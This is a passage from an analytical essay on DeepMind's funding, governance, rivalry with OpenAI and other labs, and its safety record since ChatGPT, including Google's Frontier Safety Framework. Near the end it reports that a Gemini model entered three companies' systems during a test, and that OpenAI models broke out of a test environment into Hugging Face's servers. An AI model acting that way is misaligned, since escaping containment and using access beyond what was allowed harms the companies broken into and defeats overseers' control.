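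DeepMind's managers also looked for income of their own, because a laboratory that depends on its owner's money isn't independent, whatever its legal form. DeepMind Health was partly a plan to earn revenue from hospitals. When its outside panel demanded an explanation of the business model in 2018, the managers had a reason for wanting that revenue that they could hardly discuss in public while they were still negotiating with Google. When Google absorbed the health division that November, DeepMind lost one of its few ways to fund itself.

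The other was a secret team that worked on financial trading. Trading fits Hassabis's criteria for a good problem well, because there is a great deal of past data and profit is a clear score. It is less like Go in that a strategy can stop working once other traders notice it and adapt. DeepMind preferred science to products, but it was evidently willing to pursue profit when its independence depended on it.

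The health and trading businesses would have affected the pace of AI in different ways. Hospitals need reliable products that doctors can use, so health revenue would have pushed DeepMind towards releasing things. A trading team makes more money if nobody else knows how its system works. If trading had succeeded, DeepMind could have paid for ever larger models without showing them to anyone. It would have released its work more slowly, but the research might have gone as fast as before or faster, and hardly anyone outside the company could have checked how careful it was being.

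Even the investors might not have been patient. Hodson reports that Peter Thiel put in £1.4 million of the first £2 million DeepMind raised. Thiel had said in 2009 that his biggest fear was that the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence outruns our own, would take too long to arrive, not that robots would rise up. He made his money back many times over when Google bought the company. Whoever supplied the other $4 billion of the walk-away fund might also have wanted speed, or at least returns.

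### What $15 billion would have bought

The 2018 terms came to $1.5 billion a year for ten years. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE reported in *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* that Alphabet planned capital spending of $195–205 billion for the year, 130 to 137 times the annual amount in the 2018 terms.

The comparison is striking but unfair to the 2018 deal, for several reasons:

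- Alphabet's figure is for the entire group. It pays for data centres that run search, YouTube and the cloud business as well as for training Gemini.
- Capital spending goes on buildings, chips and other equipment that last for years. DeepMind's money would have had to cover salaries, which were about two-thirds of its costs in 2019, and the day-to-day cost of computing.
- The sums are eight years apart, and nobody negotiating in 2018 was planning for the boom that followed ChatGPT.
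- An independent DeepMind could have raised more money elsewhere or earned some.

DeepMind's own costs are a better guide to how much the money would have meant at the time. The table converts them from pounds at roughly each year's exchange rate.

| Spending | Amount | Multiple of $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's expenses, 2018 | about $0.76 billion | 0.5 |
| DeepMind's expenses, 2021 | about $1.7 billion | 1.1 |
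| OpenAI's projected loss, 2026 | $14 billion | 9 |
| Alphabet's capital spending, 2025 | $91.4 billion | 61 |
| Alphabet's planned capital spending, 2026 | $195–205 billion | 130–137 |

In 2018 the deal would have given DeepMind about twice what it was spending. A shortage of money would not have held it back at the start of the language-model era, when it would have had more to spend than OpenAI did. GPT-3 cost around $5 million to train, so $1.5 billion a year would have paid for 300 such runs.

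By 2021 DeepMind's actual expenses had passed the yearly average in the deal. Money left over from earlier years would have covered the difference, but not for long once everyone was building larger models. Under the walk-away plan, the money would have run out sooner. DeepMind spent about $4.4 billion between 2018 and 2021. If it had started 2018 with $5 billion and no revenue, and kept spending at the same rate, it would have run out in the first half of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out.

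After that, a fixed sum would not have let DeepMind keep up with the largest companies. *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*, a summary of one of his interviews and not a strong source, gives an earlier forecast of $175–185 billion for Alphabet's capital spending in 2026. Alphabet then raised that forecast by about $20 billion, which is more than DeepMind would have received in total over ten years. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, reports that record capital spending had by then pushed Alphabet's free cash flow below zero for the first time since it went public in 2004.

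An independent DeepMind would probably have scaled about as fast as the real one until 2021 or 2022. After that, it could have stayed within its budget, slowed down for lack of money and fallen behind. Or it could have done what OpenAI did when donations proved too small, and found investors who expected products. The loss Axios reports for OpenAI in a single year is close to the whole $15 billion, which gives an idea of how much an independent laboratory needs to stay near the front. Hassabis told Axios at Davos that he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about raising revenue through things like advertising. Google's money gave him that freedom, so independence might have reduced the patience it was supposed to protect.

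If DeepMind had left, Google would still have had Google Brain, the inventors of the transformer, its own chips and a great deal of money. Pichai would also have had a good reason to build general AI himself, because he could no longer count on DeepMind for it. Unless the contract had restricted Google's own AI work, a successful Project Mario would have turned one company with two laboratories into two competitors. The founders would have gained outside oversight of their own systems but moved further from their other goal, which was for a single project to build general AI first.

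### "Safety isn't about governance structures"

Hassabis later concluded from the failure that safety "isn't about governance structures". He had decided to stop spending effort on what he called a "trustless negotiation", and instead to build trust with Google's leaders and rely on his standing with them. A trustless arrangement works without trust because each party can hold the other to it. Kirsch, then still at DeepMind, quoted these remarks in a thread reproduced in the blog post *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (July 2026), and called the Pentagon contract the litmus test of Hassabis's approach.

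This argument has real support, though it is probably also partly an attempt to make the best of a defeat. A governance structure only works if people are willing to use it and others go along. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent used its legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. DeepMind's nine-member board would have faced much the same problem if it had tried to stop a project that the researchers and the main funder both wanted.

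Trust also gave Hassabis authority that Project Mario could not have given him. When Google merged its laboratories in 2023, it put him in charge of both, including the researchers who would have been his competitors if DeepMind had left. According to the summary of his interview, he was speaking to Pichai every day. The chairman of an independent DeepMind might have waited weeks for a meeting, and could have done little about what Google built with its own staff.

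Personal influence only works if it is used, and outsiders can't see whether it has been. Turner sent Hassabis a proposal before Google signed the Pentagon deal in April 2026. Hassabis passed it on to senior policy staff, who Turner says left it to "wilt unattended" until Google signed. Turner had also gathered more than 250 signatures from DeepMind employees on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and suggested that Dean lead a new review body. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic but, according to Turner, didn't champion the proposal. Turner is a critic with a grievance, and an outsider can't know what Hassabis said to Pichai in private. Hassabis may have argued against the deal and lost, or may have thought it acceptable. A formal board would at least have held a vote, which would have included three people with no job at Google.

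Personal influence also ends when the person leaves. Hassabis gave up the chief executive's job in August 2026, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the laboratory day to day, reporting directly to Pichai. Engineers told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that DeepMind was losing some of its independence. Google disputed this and said the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Albergotti's sources say that nobody pushed Hassabis out and that he had been drifting away from the role for a year. If so, Google didn't betray his trust, but a safeguard that depends on one man's standing can still disappear because he would rather be doing science.

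The legal structure in Project Mario had a serious weakness, because DeepMind would have depended on Alphabet for most of its money and would have needed more long before the ten years were up. Alphabet could have pressured the board by threatening to refuse further funding, even with only three seats. But under a binding agreement, Google would have had to break a contract, win over independent board members or openly withhold money to get its way, and any of these would have been harder to do quietly than letting a proposal lapse.

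Hassabis doesn't seem to reject structures altogether. In July 2026 he proposed a standards body within the American government, modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Leading laboratories would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and the body might coordinate a slowdown if things became serious enough. The proposal fits his remark if he meant that structures inside a company don't produce safety and that rules have to bind every laboratory. His prisoners' dilemma leads to the same conclusion, because a board that restrained only DeepMind would have left its rivals free to carry on.

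His critics thought the proposal too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, complained that it had no plan for what to do once a model turned out to be dangerous. Another commenter, Eli Tyre, asked whether a company could avoid review by never releasing its model and using it internally to build stronger ones. An independent DeepMind that used secret trading profits to fund a rush to build general AI could have avoided review this way.

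## Would DeepMind have stayed the only leader without OpenAI?

By refusing to let DeepMind go, Google kept two of the world's strongest AI laboratories in one company, which helped the case for a single leader. But DeepMind would also have had to stay far ahead of everyone outside Google for the extra decade or two that Hassabis wished for. Without OpenAI, it would have had one fewer competitor, but other people would still have had the same reasons to compete.

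Altman gave his reason in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He sent the email almost three months before the SpaceX meeting, so the quarrel there can't have given him the idea. He was worried about Google's lead, which Google would have had in any world where it bought DeepMind.

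### Five possible rivals

The dates in the table are guesses about when each candidate might have come close enough to DeepMind to make it speed up. They are based on what each candidate actually did, but most are somewhat later than the real dates, because in reality everyone could copy GPT-3 from May 2020.

| Possible rival | Main strengths | Possible date |
|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | The inventors of the transformer, Google's chips | About 2022 |
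| Researchers leaving Google or DeepMind | Knowledge of unreleased systems | From about 2022 |
| Facebook | Its own AI laboratory, plenty of money | About 2024 |
| Musk | Money, fame and a dislike of Google's lead | Mid-2020s |
| Chinese laboratories | Large companies, government support | Late 2020s |

Mallaby reports that Facebook offered more money for DeepMind than Google did, and that Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg didn't seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Zuckerberg set up an AI laboratory in December 2013, before Google bought DeepMind. In May 2022 the laboratory released a language model with 175 billion parameters, the same size as GPT-3. The model was an open imitation of GPT-3, so it shows that Facebook could follow within two years but not that it would have led.

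Musk tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014, and according to Mallaby he was still bitter a year later. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, while Musk's ability to raise that much money looked doubtful. Musk might therefore have struggled to build a serious competitor alone, but he probably would have kept trying. In July 2023, five years after leaving OpenAI's board, he launched xAI. Fortune (2023) reported that he thought general AI was inevitable, wanted to influence its development, and considered it undesirable for one company to monopolise AI, which he called a "unipolar" future. That view would have given him a reason to challenge DeepMind's lead even if DeepMind was careful.

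Recruiting wasn't much of an obstacle for xAI. Fortune (2023) counted 12 people on its early staff, including Musk, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind. Kyle Kosic, who came from OpenAI, said he was excited about xAI because "the biggest danger of AI is monopolization by a couple of entities". New recruits tend to give high-minded reasons for joining a company, and the money surely attracted some of them. Still, the fear of a monopoly gave researchers a respectable motive for leaving the front-runner, and that fear would have been stronger if only one company had been in the lead.

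xAI is imperfect evidence for a world without OpenAI, since Musk founded it partly in reaction to ChatGPT. The same is true of nearly every laboratory that appeared after 2020. They show that many people were able to compete once they knew what to build. How soon they would have found that out for themselves is much less certain.

### What AlphaGo set off

DeepMind also advertised its lead with a public Go match against Lee Sedol in March 2016. People in China, where Go is thousands of years old, watched it far more closely than most Americans did. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, puts the Chinese audience at more than 280 million. In an excerpt from his book *AI Superpowers* published by the Asia Society, he writes that the match "lit a fire under the Chinese technology community". He compares it with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957 that frightened the United States into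 the space race. He runs a venture capital firm that invests in Chinese technology, so he benefits if people believe that China is excited about AI.

Others have told the same story. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, many of China's leading computer scientists attended the games and learned that AI would decide future economic and military power and that China was behind. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked Chinese player, in China. On 20 July the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with targets running to 2030. DigiChina published an English version, *Full Translation* (2017), within two weeks. By 3 August *China and the US are battling* (2017), an article on the Center for a New American Security's site, had called AlphaGo the second Sputnik.

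The dates are consistent with AlphaGo having caused the plan, but don't prove it. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* emphasizes politics more. China's leader, Xi Jinping, had taken a personal interest in AI, which gave officials a reason to push it, and the government had probably incorporated an earlier, disappointing big data strategy into the new one. DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017) describes worldwide enthusiasm for AI at the time, with Chinese start-ups selling products ranging from chatbots to English lessons. There is better evidence that commentators saw the match as China's Sputnik than that ministers did. AlphaGo probably made the plan earlier or more ambitious, but China would very likely have had some national AI policy by 2020 anyway.

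AlphaGo would have had whatever effect it had in China even if OpenAI had never existed. It beat the European champion in October 2015, two months before OpenAI was announced, and the match in Seoul was part of DeepMind's own science-first strategy. Anyone who imagines a quiet decade under DeepMind has to include AlphaGo in it or explain why Hassabis would have given up his best demonstration.

But a government plan doesn't guarantee a rival laboratory. According to an Oxford University report described in the South China Morning Post's *‘Made in China 2025’*, China was expected to be held back by a shortage of experienced researchers, little innovation in algorithms and weak hardware, with chips perhaps the hardest part. DeepSeek, which became the best-known Chinese laboratory, grew out of a hedge fund in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The connection between the Go match and a Chinese competitor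 is therefore distant and indirect.

But China's later progress suggests that technical leads are short. Mallaby told the law professor Jack Goldsmith, in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, that the best Chinese models were perhaps two to six months behind the best American ones. America's lead had shrunk under both Biden and Trump, even though the government had restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. DeepMind had no comparable power to keep chips from its competitors. However, Chinese laboratories could learn from an industry in which many companies talked about their work, and a single laboratory that kept its methods secret would have been harder to follow.

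AlphaGo may also have encouraged people to cooperate. Ten months after the match in Seoul, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangers from technology, held a conference for researchers on safe AI at Asilomar, California. The institute had already held a similar conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, so the match didn't give rise to this one, but it probably made the discussion more urgent. Hassabis and Musk sat on the same panel at Asilomar, and the participants drew up 23 non-binding principles, including one that developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety.

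One participant in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, asked whether GPT-3 was really a different kind of escalation from AlphaGo. It differed in one respect. AlphaGo gave governments and companies a reason to take AI seriously but didn't show them how to build a general system, and GPT-3 came much closer to doing that. DeepMind's demonstrations probably drew more people into the field than they turned into direct competitors.

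### Google Brain, inside the same company

Whether DeepMind would have led alone depends on whether Google Brain counts as a rival. If it doesn't, Google's combined lead looks enormous. Google would probably also have kept Ilya Sutskever, who left Google Brain to help found OpenAI and became one of the strongest believers in making simple models larger. With nearly all the leading work under one owner, a chief executive who wanted to go slowly could have told both laboratories to do so.

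Google's ownership of DeepMind also weakens this argument. If Google was the single leader, then Pichai set its pace rather than Hassabis, and Pichai had products to think about. Google Brain worked much more closely with those products than DeepMind did, and it had not asked for an ethics board or a bunker. Without OpenAI, the first strong language model might well have come from Google Brain, since DeepMind was slow to take language seriously. Sutskever might have argued for bigger models inside Google, with far more money behind him than OpenAI had in its early years.

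Google Brain was already developing language models. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, its researchers described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, which they later developed into the much larger LaMDA. Google had also begun using a transformer called BERT to interpret search queries in October 2019, though most users never noticed. So Google was deploying language models commercially before anyone outside the company could talk to one, and its search revenue could have paid for larger ones.

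Google also had commercial reasons to delay release. A chatbot that invents facts could damage people's trust in its search engine, and one that answers questions directly might give them fewer reasons to click on advertisements. Google kept Meena and LaMDA from the general public for years. Without serious competitors, it might have continued to do so, which makes slower release the most plausible part of the case that a field led by DeepMind would have moved more slowly. But this isn't evidence that Google would have stopped making the models more capable.

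When a company holds back a product, the people who built it can also leave and release a rival. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, and Daniel De Freitas, who had led the work on Meena, wanted Google to let the public use their chatbot. Google refused, and in 2021 they left to found Character.AI, which opened its own chatbots to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. OpenAI had by then made investors keen on language models, so without OpenAI the two might have found it harder to raise money. But they had started work on Meena before GPT-3 existed, and they left out of frustration with Google.

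### How long a lead might last

A simple sum shows how much the argument asks for. Suppose that the chance of a serious rival appearing is the same every year, and call it *p*. The chance that DeepMind still leads alone after *n* years is then

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

Nobody knows *p*, so the rates below are invented.

| Chance of a rival each year | Still alone after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
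|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 77 per cent | 60 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 59 per cent | 35 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 33 per cent | 11 per cent | 1 per cent |

For DeepMind to have at least an even chance of leading alone for ten years, the chance of a rival emerging in any given year has to be below about 6.7 per cent, or about 3.4 per cent for twenty years.

Those figures are low for a field with several plausible entrants. If each of the five candidates in the earlier table had only a 3 per cent chance of appearing each year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one appeared in a given year would be about 14 per cent. DeepMind would then have roughly a 22 per cent chance of still being alone after ten years.

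History gives little help in choosing a rate. OpenAI appeared about five years after DeepMind began, and a single arrival in five years is compatible with all three rows. The sum also simplifies in ways that pull in different directions:

- The candidates wouldn't have acted independently. One striking result could have brought in several at once, or its absence could have kept them all out. This makes long quiet spells somewhat more likely than the figure of 22 per cent suggests.
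- The rate would probably have risen as chips got cheaper and results more impressive. At 5 per cent a year for five years and 20 per cent for the next five, the chance of still leading alone is 25 per cent.
- A rival's arrival needn't end the leader's caution immediately. DeepMind might have ignored a newcomer for years, as it largely ignored OpenAI's early language models.

Entering the field was also cheap in the early years. One of the LessWrong participants doubted that laboratories would have cooperated, because AI needed so little capital compared with its strategic value. That was a fair description of the period when OpenAI trained its first language models. Costs later rose enough to shut most people out, but they rose so fast because of the race. With less of a race, frontier research would have stayed cheap for longer, and more people could have afforded to join it.

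### Did OpenAI spoil a plan to cooperate?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned about general AI for longer than almost anyone. In a Twitter post that set off the LessWrong discussion, he blamed OpenAI's founders for destroying a "nascent spirit of cooperation" and wrote that the harm outweighed everything else the people involved had done in their lives. According to Big Think, he later told the journalist Ezra Klein that he realised humanity "probably wasn't going to survive this" on the day OpenAI launched.

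The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar accusation in early 2023, in a post that *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* quotes at length. He wrote that people who worried about AI in the early 2010s had wanted above all to avoid a race. DeepMind was the first big AI company, so their plan was to let it "go slowly, get everything right, and avoid hype". Alexander said that Musk "murdered that plan" by founding OpenAI.

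Alexander remembered the situation differently at the time. Six days after OpenAI's launch, Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, imagined a race between Dr Good, who tests her AI for as long as it takes, and Dr Amoral, who only wants to finish first:

1. Dr Amoral wins any fair race, because skipping the tests is quicker.
2. Dr Good can win only if the race is unfair, with the best researchers all joining her because they understand the danger.
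3. If Dr Good publishes her results, Dr Amoral can download them and run the finished system while she is still testing it.

His main complaint about OpenAI was the third step, its promise to share its work with everyone. Much the same complaint applies to DeepMind, which later published Chinchilla. But at the end of the essay he wrote that people in the field had given him the impression that competition was already heating up, with "various Dr. Amorals" moving faster than anyone had expected. Given this, he wrote, OpenAI looked "more like an act of desperation".

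In 2015 Alexander thought OpenAI had joined a race, but in 2023 he thought it had started one. The earlier account is better evidence about 2015 because he wrote it before he knew how things would turn out. Still, it isn't strong evidence, because he didn't name the teams or the people he had talked to. He may also have realized later how much more aggressive OpenAI was than the others.

His 2023 post gives another reason to doubt that the plan he mourns would have worked. He points out that no laboratory had kept a commanding lead. OpenAI caught up with DeepMind, and within months of OpenAI's language models, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones. Small start-ups also soon matched DALL-E, OpenAI's system for making pictures from written descriptions. If leads are so short, DeepMind's might not have lasted either. But Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI and took their experience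 with them, so that case of catching up depended on OpenAI having existed.

In the LessWrong discussion, one critic of OpenAI argued that its founding had left two world-leading laboratories instead of one, which made any agreement to slow down harder to reach. The critic conceded that more laboratories would plausibly have appeared anyway before the dangerous period, and said that OpenAI "made it happen faster". Another participant doubted that there had been much prospect of cooperation to lose. Someone also said that the order of the laboratories didn't matter, because it would have been about as bad if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind.

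This last point helps separate the question of whether a second serious laboratory was bound to appear from the question of whether several laboratories were bound to race. People often treat the two as one. Yudkowsky's complaint is mostly about the race, and someone can agree with him about that while thinking that DeepMind would have stopped being the only leader within a few years.

Mallaby thinks a single effort was never going to last because too many powerful people wanted to be the one who built general AI. In his biography, he describes OpenAI's founding as the Fall in the eyes of those who believed in a single project, and says Hassabis felt that Musk and Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans at SpaceX and then double-crossed him. Mallaby told Goldsmith that if Hassabis quit today to become a professor, the race would carry on. That is surely right about 2026, but we can infer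 little from it about 2015, when there were far fewer competitors and far less money.

Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the book, isn't convinced that the race was inevitable. He points out that countries have agreed to limit nuclear weapons despite being more hostile to each other than America and China are now. He also thinks the book's evidence suggests that Musk and Altman started the race for reasons unrelated to China. If personal quarrels and ambitions set it off, different people might have avoided it. Musk later gave this view some support in a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, saying that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and that it had ended up accelerating AI, which he hadn't intended. According to MyJoyOnline, he said of AI's progress in the same interview that "even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't".

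The nuclear comparison supports cooperation better than it supports a single leader. The United States started with a monopoly on the bomb and guarded its secrets closely, but five countries had the bomb by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty was negotiated in 1968. The treaty helped to stop that number from growing quickly. Mallaby himself wants a similar arrangement for AI, in which governments would track large clusters of chips and restrict models that anyone can download. Goldsmith doubts it would work, because inspectors would have to watch private companies, data and software as well as a few kinds of dangerous material.

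A pact among several laboratories would also have needed partners who saw a reason to sign. In 2015 the safety movement's plan for DeepMind was an understanding among a small group of people. Neither Facebook nor most academic researchers had agreed to it, and Page and Schmidt, who controlled DeepMind's owner, thought the danger was exaggerated.

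## How has DeepMind behaved since ChatGPT?

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and DeepMind has had close rivals ever since. Its behaviour in those years shows how cautious it remained when caution risked leaving it behind, and who had the final say over its work. We can't tell from this what DeepMind would have done without close rivals.

Signs that DeepMind has hurried since ChatGPT are weak evidence that it would have hurried without rivals. People who think it would have been careful on its own also expect it to hurry under competition, as Hassabis's prisoners' dilemma predicts. Signs of caution are stronger evidence, provided DeepMind gave something up for it, because a laboratory that holds back when rivals can overtake it would probably also have held back without them.

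To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a careful laboratory would rush in a race 80 per cent of the time and a careless one 95 per cent. Someone who starts out thinking DeepMind is equally likely to be either should become 80 per cent confident that it is careful if they see it hold back, but their confidence should fall only to about 46 per cent if they see it rush.

### From "code red" to Gemini

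Nolan recounts that Google's managers declared a "code red" in late 2022 because they feared ChatGPT would hurt the search business. In March 2023 Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to users in the United States and Britain. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, the language model that Google had been keeping from the general public. LaMDA still made things up, but Google stopped holding it back once a competitor had a chatbot that people liked.

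Hassabis said of the situation after ChatGPT, "This is wartime". In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and told the combined laboratory to build one family of models, Gemini. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), Hassabis explained that running two groups was getting complicated and that even Google didn't have enough computing power for two attempts to build the most capable models in the world.

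Without a race, Google would have had much less reason to merge the laboratories. The merger made Hassabis responsible for the technology inside Google's products. He told Fortune that Google DeepMind was the company's "engine room" and that he was very proud of "getting the shipping culture going". On a podcast in April 2026, he said the laboratory had needed to "be scrappier, be faster, ship things really quickly", according to *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*.

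He seems to have been good at it. Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, outperformed its rivals and led OpenAI to declare its own code red. About 750 million people a month were using Gemini by the end of that year.

The lead was brief. At its conference in May 2026, Google promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro the following month. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reports that Google missed that date and another in mid-July, then said in September that it would not release the model at all. In August, Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's strongest released model was behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories.

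Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the model was delayed because Google had failed to make writing computer code a priority. One of them said Google had been preoccupied in 2025 with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. One of the engineers had been working 60-hour weeks to catch up. Some company sources partly blamed low morale, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Neither report gives safety as a reason for the delay, though it could look like restraint from outside. Something similar had happened with large language models a few years earlier, when DeepMind backed the wrong priority and then had to hurry.

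### The Frontier Safety Framework

DeepMind's most formal commitment to caution since ChatGPT is its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for testing powerful models and deciding what to do if they turn out to be dangerous. DeepMind published the first version in May 2024, after Anthropic and OpenAI had published comparable policies in 2023.

Google has revised the framework three times. The second version added ways to deal with models that deceive the people overseeing them, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). The third version covered more kinds of risk, as Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. The latest revision catches some risks earlier and requires better security against insiders and well-funded thieves, according to an outside summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

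| Version | Date | Main content or change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Danger levels for autonomy, biology, cyberattacks and AI research |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Measures against deceptive models |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Harmful manipulation added as a risk |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Earlier warning levels, stricter security |

Google published version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on the same day that it dropped its public pledge on weapons and surveillance. The new version added rules about what Google's models might do by themselves or when used by criminals, whereas the pledge had covered what its customers might do with them.

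Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the latest version in the table, works roughly as follows:

1. Google defines "critical capability levels", the abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody added safeguards. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and research that speeds up AI itself.
2. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, staff test how close it comes to each level. They set an alert threshold that should go off before the model gets there.
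3. If the model crosses the threshold, they study the risk and draw up a response. This usually combines security, to stop anyone stealing the model, with deployment safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring how people use it.
4. Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For a model that has reached a critical level, staff must also write a safety case, a reasoned argument that it is safe enough.

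The fourth step has an important exception. When the danger is that people might misuse a model, Google requires adequate deployment safeguards only for release outside the company, "not internal deployment or further development". When the danger is that the model might speed up AI research, Google also requires them for high-risk uses inside the company, but not for further development. Google can therefore keep improving a model that it considers too dangerous to release.

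Security is a condition for further development, but Google can meet it by judging its own protection adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies give similar models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists Google DeepMind among eight companies whose policies include conditions for halting development. Google's policy does include such a condition, but one that a company can satisfy by keeping up with its peers is unlikely to halt development for long.

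So the framework mostly provides for slower release and more care, and does little to slow the development of more capable models. A company could still keep a model in-house and use it to build stronger ones, a possibility Eli Tyre raised about Hassabis's proposed standards body.

Google also allows its staff to consider what people can already get elsewhere when judging whether a model is safe enough to release. If other public models are as capable and have few safeguards, Google's release probably adds little risk. This reasoning is sensible for any one company, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Google acknowledges part of the problem when it says that some safeguards are worth much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

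One of the better arguments for a single leader is that DeepMind, without rivals, could not have excused a risky release by pointing to another company's model. But without rivals, it might never have written its Frontier Safety Framework. It published the first version after its rivals had published theirs, and four days before a summit in Seoul where governments asked AI companies for such policies.

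### Two weeks for Argon

On 30 September 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, and gave early access to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and the American government. Google restricted access because of fears that hackers would use the model against banks, hospitals and governments, according to The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Early testers had already used it to find a flaw that exposed personal information in software used by hospitals around the world.

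This restraint had a downside for Google, which had just abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro and badly needed a good model to sell. But the downside was small, because the restricted phase lasted only two weeks, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. On 13 October Google opened Argon to paying customers worldwide. It charged developers an introductory price that would double after November, presumably to win customers back quickly.

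DeepMind kept Gopher to itself for the 23 months before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field cared about language models, even though Gopher was far less capable of doing harm than later models. The periods before and after ChatGPT aren't strictly comparable, since DeepMind had no plans for a Gopher product. But they suggest that a laboratory will delay a release for much less time when it has customers to lose.

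By the time Google announced Argon, its rivals and the US government expected it to be careful, though it may well have wanted to be anyway. The Standard notes that Anthropic had already restricted its most advanced model in the same way. In June the government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, and it then set up a voluntary process for vetting powerful ones. The day before Google's announcement, Pichai signed an accord at the White House in which technology companies promised to police their own systems.

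Google documented Argon thoroughly. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and includes outside tests for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation risks. On the day of the wide release, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety.

### A late safety report and an undisclosed break-in

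Google had done worse in 2025. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly in late March but didn't publish a model card until mid-April, and the card had little detail. Google said the first release had been experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a promise it made at the 2024 Seoul summit to be open about its safety testing.

Google may have run all the tests before release and written up the results late. But outsiders couldn't tell, and they had nothing to read until the public had been using the model for three weeks. Calling a model experimental makes little difference to its risks if anyone can use it. The complaint is more serious for a company that asks people to trust its judgement, as Google did in a different way when it signed its classified contract with the Pentagon.

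A more worrying episode came to light in September 2026. The Indian Express reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test, and that Google confirmed this only after a press report. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, so Google's accident was not unusual for the industry. Google's silence is harder to excuse, because other laboratories could have used the information to make their own tests safer, and Hassabis has long said he wants laboratories to cooperate on this sort of problem.

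Competition explains some of this, because a company trying to win back customers doesn't want to publicize a break-in. But a company without rivals also has reasons to hide an embarrassing accident from governments, newspapers and the firms it has broken into, and outsiders would have found it harder to notice that something was missing.

### Hassabis on slowing down

Hassabis kept arguing for more caution while his laboratory was shipping faster. In the same month as the podcast about being scrappier, he told a London audience that he had "this gnawing feeling" about "getting AGI safely over the line", which he said was much more important than the commercial race. Ahmed, who was there, reports in *Forget the chatbot wars* (2026) that Hassabis thought this would be very hard in the current political climate.

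On 14 July, Hassabis published a proposal for an American standards body, funded by the AI laboratories, that could coordinate a slowdown. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), he wrote that general AI was probably "only a few short years away" and that the world was not ready.

Google was behind when Hassabis proposed a slowdown, and a slowdown helps whoever is behind. His proposal is less impressive than it would have been the previous November, when Gemini 3 was in front. But Google's position can't be the whole explanation. Hassabis had talked about pausing near general AI years earlier, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown when his own company was among the leaders. Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, and Yeni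 Şafak reported that month that Hassabis also supported the call.

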